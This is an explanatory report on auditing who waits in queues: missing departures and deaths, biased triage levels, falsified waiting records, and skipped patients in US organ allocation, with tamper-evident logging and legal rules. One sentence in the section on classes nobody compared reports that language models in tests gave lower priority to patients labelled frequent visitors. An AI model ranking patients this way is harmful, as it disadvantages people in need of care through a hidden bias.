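To infer an objective from the order of service, auditors need a record of who waited and for how long. That record leaves some people out, and some of its entries contain errors that no statistical test can correct.

### People who leave or die

A list of completed waits omits anyone who gives up after three hours or dies before their turn. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) notes that dozens of people a day come off the US organ waiting list because they have died or become too sick for a transplant.

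People don't leave at random either. *Waiting Patiently* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2015) studied patients who walked out of a hospital emergency department. Seeing one more person in the queue raised the chance of leaving by the same amount as 25 extra minutes of waiting, and seeing one more person arrive was equivalent to 5 extra minutes. Patients also reacted to being overtaken. If an allocator keeps passing over one class, more of its members may go home, and the figures will then omit their long waits.

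Suppose 100 class B patients arrive at an emergency department with the same need level, and those who give up do so at the end of an hour:

| Hour | Waiting at the start | Seen | Left unseen | Estimated share still waiting if nobody had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Second | 40 | 10 | 10 | 45% |
| Third | 20 | 5 | 5 | 34% |
| Fourth | 10 | 5 | 5 | 17% |

Staff saw 60 class B patients, 50 of them within two hours, so 83% of completed waits in that class were under two hours. If no class A patients left without being seen, and staff saw 80% of them within two hours, class B would seem slightly better off.

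The last column corrects this with the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool of survival analysis, which counts each patient who left as waiting until the moment of departure. In the first hour, staff saw 40 of the 100 people waiting, so 60% were still unseen. In the second, they saw 10 of the 40 still there, so three quarters of those were still unseen. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.75 gives an estimated 45% unseen after two hours. By this estimate, staff would have seen only 55% of class B within two hours if everyone had stayed.

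The method assumes that the people who left would have waited about as long as those who stayed. Batt and Terwiesch's results give a reason to doubt that, because people are more likely to leave when the queue is long. The auditor can avoid this assumption by calculating the two extremes. If none of the 30 people who left in the first two hours would have been seen in that time, the figure for class B is 50%. If all of them would have been, it is 80%, which only equals the figure for class A.

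When people die while waiting, it is better to report what happened to everyone who joined the queue, because it makes little sense to ask how long those who died would otherwise have waited. SRTR's *Program-Specific Report (PSR) Timeline* lists tables of this kind for US transplant centres, including death rates on the waiting list and the percentage of candidates who got a transplant, by demographic group.

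All of this requires knowing when each person left. Emergency staff often discover that a patient has gone only when they call the name and nobody answers, so they should also record when they last saw the patient. People refused at the door never join the queue, so they need a separate record.

### A biased need level

Comparing patients at the same need level can't reveal bias in how that level was measured. US kidney patients can start to build up waiting time before they need dialysis, once their kidneys filter an estimated 20 millilitres of blood a minute or less. Until recently, the common formulas for this estimate gave Black patients a higher figure than other patients with the same test results. One formula multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.16. A white patient with an estimate of 18 therefore qualified, while a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same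 test results was given an estimate of about 21 and did not qualify.

An audit that measured waits from the official starting date would have missed this, because the lost months came before that date. A national policy restored those months in 2023. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, although transplant rates have since begun to fall again.

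To find a bias like this, the auditor needs the measurements behind each level and a record of what happened to the patient afterwards. If 10% of level 3 patients from the east later need intensive care, compared with 5% from the west, the eastern patients were probably sicker than their level implied. A longer wait could also have made them sicker, so the auditor might look first at patients who waited 15 minutes or less. Deaths and laboratory results are safer measures than admissions, because the same bias could affect whom doctors admit.

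The record should also keep every earlier triage level. Many systems store only the latest one, so a patient who waited three hours at level 4 before a nurse corrected it to level 2 can appear in the data as a level 2 patient whom staff treated soon after the correction.

### When a target shapes the record

Emergency departments in England have a target to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival, and departures bunch just before the four-hour mark. Staff may really be hurrying to finish in time, so the bunching doesn't prove that entries are false. But sicker patients who have already waited more than four hours may be worse off as a result of the hurry.

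Two classes can also meet the target equally often even if the patients who miss it stay far longer in one class than in the other, which is another reason to compare full distributions. To check the recorded times, an auditor can use records from departments that aren't judged on the target, such as the ward's log of when a patient arrived. If the emergency department stopped its clock at 3:58 and the ward logged the patient more than an hour later, the hospital should explain where the patient was in between.

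Unofficial waiting lists hid delays at US veterans' hospitals in 2014. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported that May that 1,700 veterans waiting for primary care in Phoenix were not on the official electronic list. The hospital's figures gave an average wait of 24 days for a sample of 226 veterans, but the inspector general found that they had waited an average of 115 days. No test of the official list could have found the missing veterans, whom investigators found in other lists and paperwork. This is a good reason to take the start of a wait from a source that the people judged on waiting times don't control, such as the log of the first phone call or online request.

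### Classes that nobody compared

In UT Southwestern's tests, language models gave patients lower priority when they were labelled frequent visitors. An audit by race, sex and income would miss that preference. Audits can also easily miss geographic differences, which national averages hide. New US rules for livers were meant to serve the sickest patients wherever they lived, and the contractor that ran the system said they were saving lives. The Markup's *Poorer states suffer under new organ donation rules* (2023) compared states and found that adult liver transplants in Alabama had fallen by 44%, to 72, although liver disease kills twice as many people per head there as in New York. The old rules may have favoured Alabama, so the fall does not establish that the new ones are unfair.

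One remedy is to find the classes from the data. The auditor first calculates how much longer each patient waited than they would have in a replay of the declared rule, then trains a model to predict that difference from everything in the patient's file. Whatever predicts it best, such as a postcode or a referring doctor, is worth investigating. A search this wide will always find something, so the auditor should test each suspicion on months of data that were not used to train the model.

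### A ranked list for every organ

The US transplant system has a much more precise declared rule than most hospitals do, and people departed from it thousands of times a year. More than 100,000 people are waiting for an organ. GAO, the congressional watchdog, counts 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024 and an average of 13 deaths a day on the waiting list.

For every donated organ, an algorithm ranks the compatible patients by medical urgency, waiting time, distance and other factors. One of 55 regional non-profits, called organ procurement organisations, should then offer the organ to the first patient's doctor, and to the next patient's if that doctor declines. People decide whether to follow the ranking, so this case is evidence about human allocators.

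The share of organs allocated out of order rose from about 1% in 2019 to 18% in 2024, according to the chair of the group examining the practice (*AOOS Workgroup Update*, Wilkerson, 2025). *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review) puts the 2024 figure at 19% of deceased-donor transplants. Most out-of-order allocation happens through "open offers", in which the procurement organisation picks a hospital and lets it give the organ to any of its patients.

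The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the case of Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had been on the kidney waiting list for nearly a decade. He was first in line for a kidney that matched him unusually well. An Illinois hospital had received it for a multi-organ operation, which fell through. The procurement organisation let the hospital keep the kidney, which went to a man 3,557 places further down the list. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours and could have lasted up to 48.

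### Whether skipping saves organs

The procurement organisations say they skip patients to keep organs from going to waste. Regulators grade the organisations on how many organs they recover and place, and can replace the worst performers. Regulators and insurers judge transplant centres on how many patients survive the first year after a transplant. The American Society of Nephrology says these incentives conflict, because centres want the best kidneys and procurement organisations need to place the marginal ones too.

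AOPO (2025), the organisations' trade association, says that transplant centres had declined each kidney saved in this way more than 200 times on average. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) found in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* that the median place on the list at which skipping began fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. Both figures can be true despite the apparent conflict, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals would greatly raise the average, and refusals can continue after skipping begins. The median is a better guide to the typical case, and it suggests that organisations now often start skipping early in the list.

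It is harder to say whether skipping reduces waste. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from under 20% in 2019 to about 28% in 2025, according to OPTN (2025), the national network that sets the allocation rules. But procurement organisations were also recovering organs from older and sicker donors, and the share might have been even higher without skipping.

More recently, the trends reversed. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the years before and after November 2024. The share of transplanted kidneys allocated out of order fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons used rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. These changes count against the claim that only skipping keeps kidneys from being wasted, but they don't refute it, because a new method of scoring kidneys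 began at the same time and organisations recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, perhaps leaving out some of the worst.

Even if skipping helps, procurement organisations may not have the authority to do it. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes advice from the US health department, HHS, that the federal rule on wasted organs allows transplant centres, but not procurement organisations, to depart from the list in some cases.

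### Who received the skipped kidneys

Most donors have two kidneys, which allows an unusually good comparison. Yu and colleagues found 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 with one kidney that went to a patient in order and another that went out of order. The donor's age and health were therefore the same in both cases. The recipients were not:

| Recipients | Kidney given in order | Kidney given out of order |
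|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, if any | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Median place on the list | 9 | 462 |

Survival did not differ significantly between the two groups. The out-of-order kidneys spent longer without a blood supply, a median of 24.1 hours against 19.4, so skipping did not get them transplanted sooner than their partner kidneys.

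The table probably overstates what skipping did to each class. A patient's place depends mainly on waiting time, so people around place 462 would tend to have spent less time on dialysis than people around place 9 even if every doctor in between had declined an offer. The kidneys weren't perfectly matched either, since 58% of the out-of-order ones were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to transplant.

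The ideal comparison would be with the patient who would have received the second kidney if the organisation had kept to the list. A replay can't identify that patient, because the record doesn't show which of the skipped doctors would have accepted.

Studies also disagree about race. *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs* (Glasgow, 2025) summarises earlier research in which recipients of out-of-order kidneys were less likely to be white. The studies cover different years and may use different comparison groups. The choice of racial categories could also matter. In the paired kidneys, Asian patients did better out of order and Black patients did worse, so a single "non-white" category would obscure these opposite results.

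### What the transplant record left out

For years, a committee reviewed skipped patients case by case. The New York Times found that it closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, usually after concluding that the organ had been at risk of going to waste. In its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, concedes that monthly reviews led to no meaningful action against non-compliance. Skipping had also become too common for reviewers to examine each case closely, much as a backlog had overwhelmed Arslan's simulated auditors.

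Reviewers could learn little from the records. Current and former employees at 14 procurement organisations told the newspaper that their organisations obscured open offers. Many said they phoned doctors directly, which left no details in the central system. Several said they logged an open offer only if it succeeded, which would make the practice look more effective than it was. Others said they always gave "time constraints" as the reason, even when that was false.

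Some out-of-order allocations were recorded under the wrong code. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* searched the free text that staff entered beside the code for "other". It found 430 kidney transplants in 2023 that had clearly gone out of order, 12% of that year's out-of-order total. Five organisations accounted for 66% of the 430. Anyone who counted only the official out-of-order codes would have underestimated how often those five departed from the sequence.

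Transplant centres can also pass over their own patients, and time stamps have helped to reveal this. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, examined 27,793 kidney transplants from 2015 to 2018, after removing cases with an obvious medical or logistical reason. They looked for centres that declined a kidney for at least four higher-ranked patients at the same moment and accepted it for a lower-ranked patient then or earlier. This pattern suggests the centre chose the recipient first.

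Patients whom centres skipped in this way had waited an average of 1.64 years for a first offer, compared with 1.37 years for others. The practice did not significantly improve recipients' survival, though the centres may have had good reasons that aren't in the data. The time when a centre learned of the offer would help to reconstruct what happened, but it was missing from 67.2% of records.

### The federal dashboard and after

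On 27 August 2025, the government launched a public dashboard of organs allocated out of order. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the share was 15.2% that June. According to HHS (2025), the dashboard shows patterns by organisation and period. This helps auditors find organisations that skip patients unusually often, but they also need to know which patients are skipped.

HRSA now also produces compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). They are not public, because an organisation may handle so few organs in a month that the figures could identify a patient. Pooling a year of data, or giving researchers confidential access, would reduce that risk.

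In April 2026, the network's board heard that skipping had fallen since 2025, though the summary by OPTN (2026) gives no figure. A working group had also written a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record. Until then, the network had consistently tracked only organs that surgeons later transplanted. Some other parts of the reform were still in development or on hold.

The affair may already have reduced organ donations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donations from the recently deceased fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade, and that an analysis pointed to signs of public mistrust. Other scandals over organ recovery came to light in the same period, so it is unclear how much the skipping contributed.

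A better declared rule could make much of the skipping unnecessary. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, propose a list that changes as doctors refuse an organ and test results arrive. A kidney with a bad biopsy could then move quickly to patients likely to accept it, without anyone deviating from the list. They also suggest offering a hard-to-place organ to several centres at once and giving it to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. Britain's fast-track scheme works similarly, but it has only 12 centres to contact, whereas the United States has more than 200.

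### A minimum record

The network's kidney committee argued in August 2025 about whether anyone could audit its time stamps, which its data advisers had called "a moving target". According to the minutes, the system logs electronic offers automatically and doesn't overwrite them. But procurement staff enter the time of acceptance themselves, have 30 days to record whom they skipped, and can make offers by phone that the system never captures. Even a secure log can therefore omit the decision an auditor most needs to see.

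For most queues, an auditor needs at least the following:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Everyone waiting at each choice, with class and need level | Who was passed over, and for whom |
| Times of arrival, start and finish that the allocator cannot edit | Clocks that start late or stop early, and idle capacity |
| Refusals, departures and deaths, with times | People missing from completed waits |
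| Every need level, with its time and the data behind it | Biased levels, and upgrades used as favours |

Where people can decline what they are offered, the record also needs to include every offer, even those that failed. Ashlagi and Roth point out that the transplant system does not record open offers that no centre accepts, or the times of primary offers (those that follow a provisional acceptance).

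For the first row of the table, a scheduler can log arrivals, starts, departures and changes of level. An auditor can use that log to reconstruct who was waiting at any moment, and the log needs only a few entries per request. Listing the whole queue at each choice would take many more, especially for AI hardware. A scheduler that makes 100 choices a second among 1,000 waiting requests would produce 100,000 entries a second that way.

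A separate system should timestamp the entries. It can protect old entries with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a short code calculated from its contents and the code before it. Changing an old entry then breaks every later code, and anyone outside who kept a copy of the codes would notice. A hash chain can't prevent false or missing entries, so auditors still need to compare a sample of entries with phone logs or laboratory records.

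Keeping better records can slow the work down. One member of the kidney committee, who accepts many open offers, warned that a blanket requirement for electronic notices could leave more kidneys unused. He said that a kidney has often been cold for 10 to 12 hours by the time organisations call him, and that he sometimes accepts one his centre's coordinators have already rejected. The committee's chair asked whether a system could instead record the time of a phone call, which would avoid the delay and preserve most of the evidence.

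### Drawing lots and capping waits

A hospital can also reduce the allocator's discretion to pursue a hidden objective by drawing lots among patients with equal need. The allocator then can't favour one class of patients in those choices. Somebody else must draw the lots in advance, or the allocator could redraw until a patient from the favoured class came up.

Choosing people by lot makes waits less predictable. In the walk-in clinic with a load of 0.9, choosing everyone at random would leave the mean wait at 90 minutes but raise the standard deviation from about 100 minutes to 157. Some people would wait far longer than others who arrived after them, which is hard to justify to those kept waiting. Using lots for one choice in ten would do much less harm and still give auditors a fair sample to compare with the rest. Some discretion could also shift to the assignment of need levels, as it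 could under a strict order of arrival.

A maximum wait protects against starvation because anyone who reaches the limit goes next, but it works well only if the clinic has enough capacity. In a first-come, first-served clinic, about 8% of patients wait more than four hours at a load of 0.9. At a load of 0.98, about 61% do, and the average wait is over eight hours. Reordering the queue can't change that average unless it favours short consultations, so the clinic couldn't keep a promise that nobody will wait more than four hours. Most people in the waiting room would be past the limit, and urgent patients would have to queue behind them unless the rule exempted the most urgent levels.

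The limit can also become a target. Staff in Vancouver seemed to feel less pressure to call patients whose waits had already passed the official goal, so priority should keep rising after the limit. An operator can meet any limit by refusing more people, so it should publish how many it refuses alongside its longest waits.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their makers must examine the training data for bias and build in automatic logging, and hospitals that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Amendments known as the digital omnibus delay these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The logs could supply part of the minimum record, but the Act does not require anyone to report waiting times by class.

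In the United States, a 2024 federal rule requires many insurers to publish prior authorisation figures every year, beginning in 2026, including the shares of requests approved and denied and the average and median time to a decision. The rule covers private Medicare plans and Medicaid, among others, but not traditional Medicare, where WISeR operates. It does not require a breakdown by class, but a separate 2024 rule required private Medicare plans to compare approvals and decision times for people with low incomes or disabilities against those for other members. In November 2025, the government proposed repealing that requirement.

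England comes closest to publishing what an auditor would want. Since July 2025, NHS England has released figures on waits for planned hospital treatment by ethnicity, area deprivation, age and sex. This is a national publication, and it does not require every queue operator or maker of triage software to report the same breakdown. The groups may need different treatments with different queues, so a gap in the totals is a reason to compare patients with the same need, but is not yet evidence that anyone prefers one group to another.
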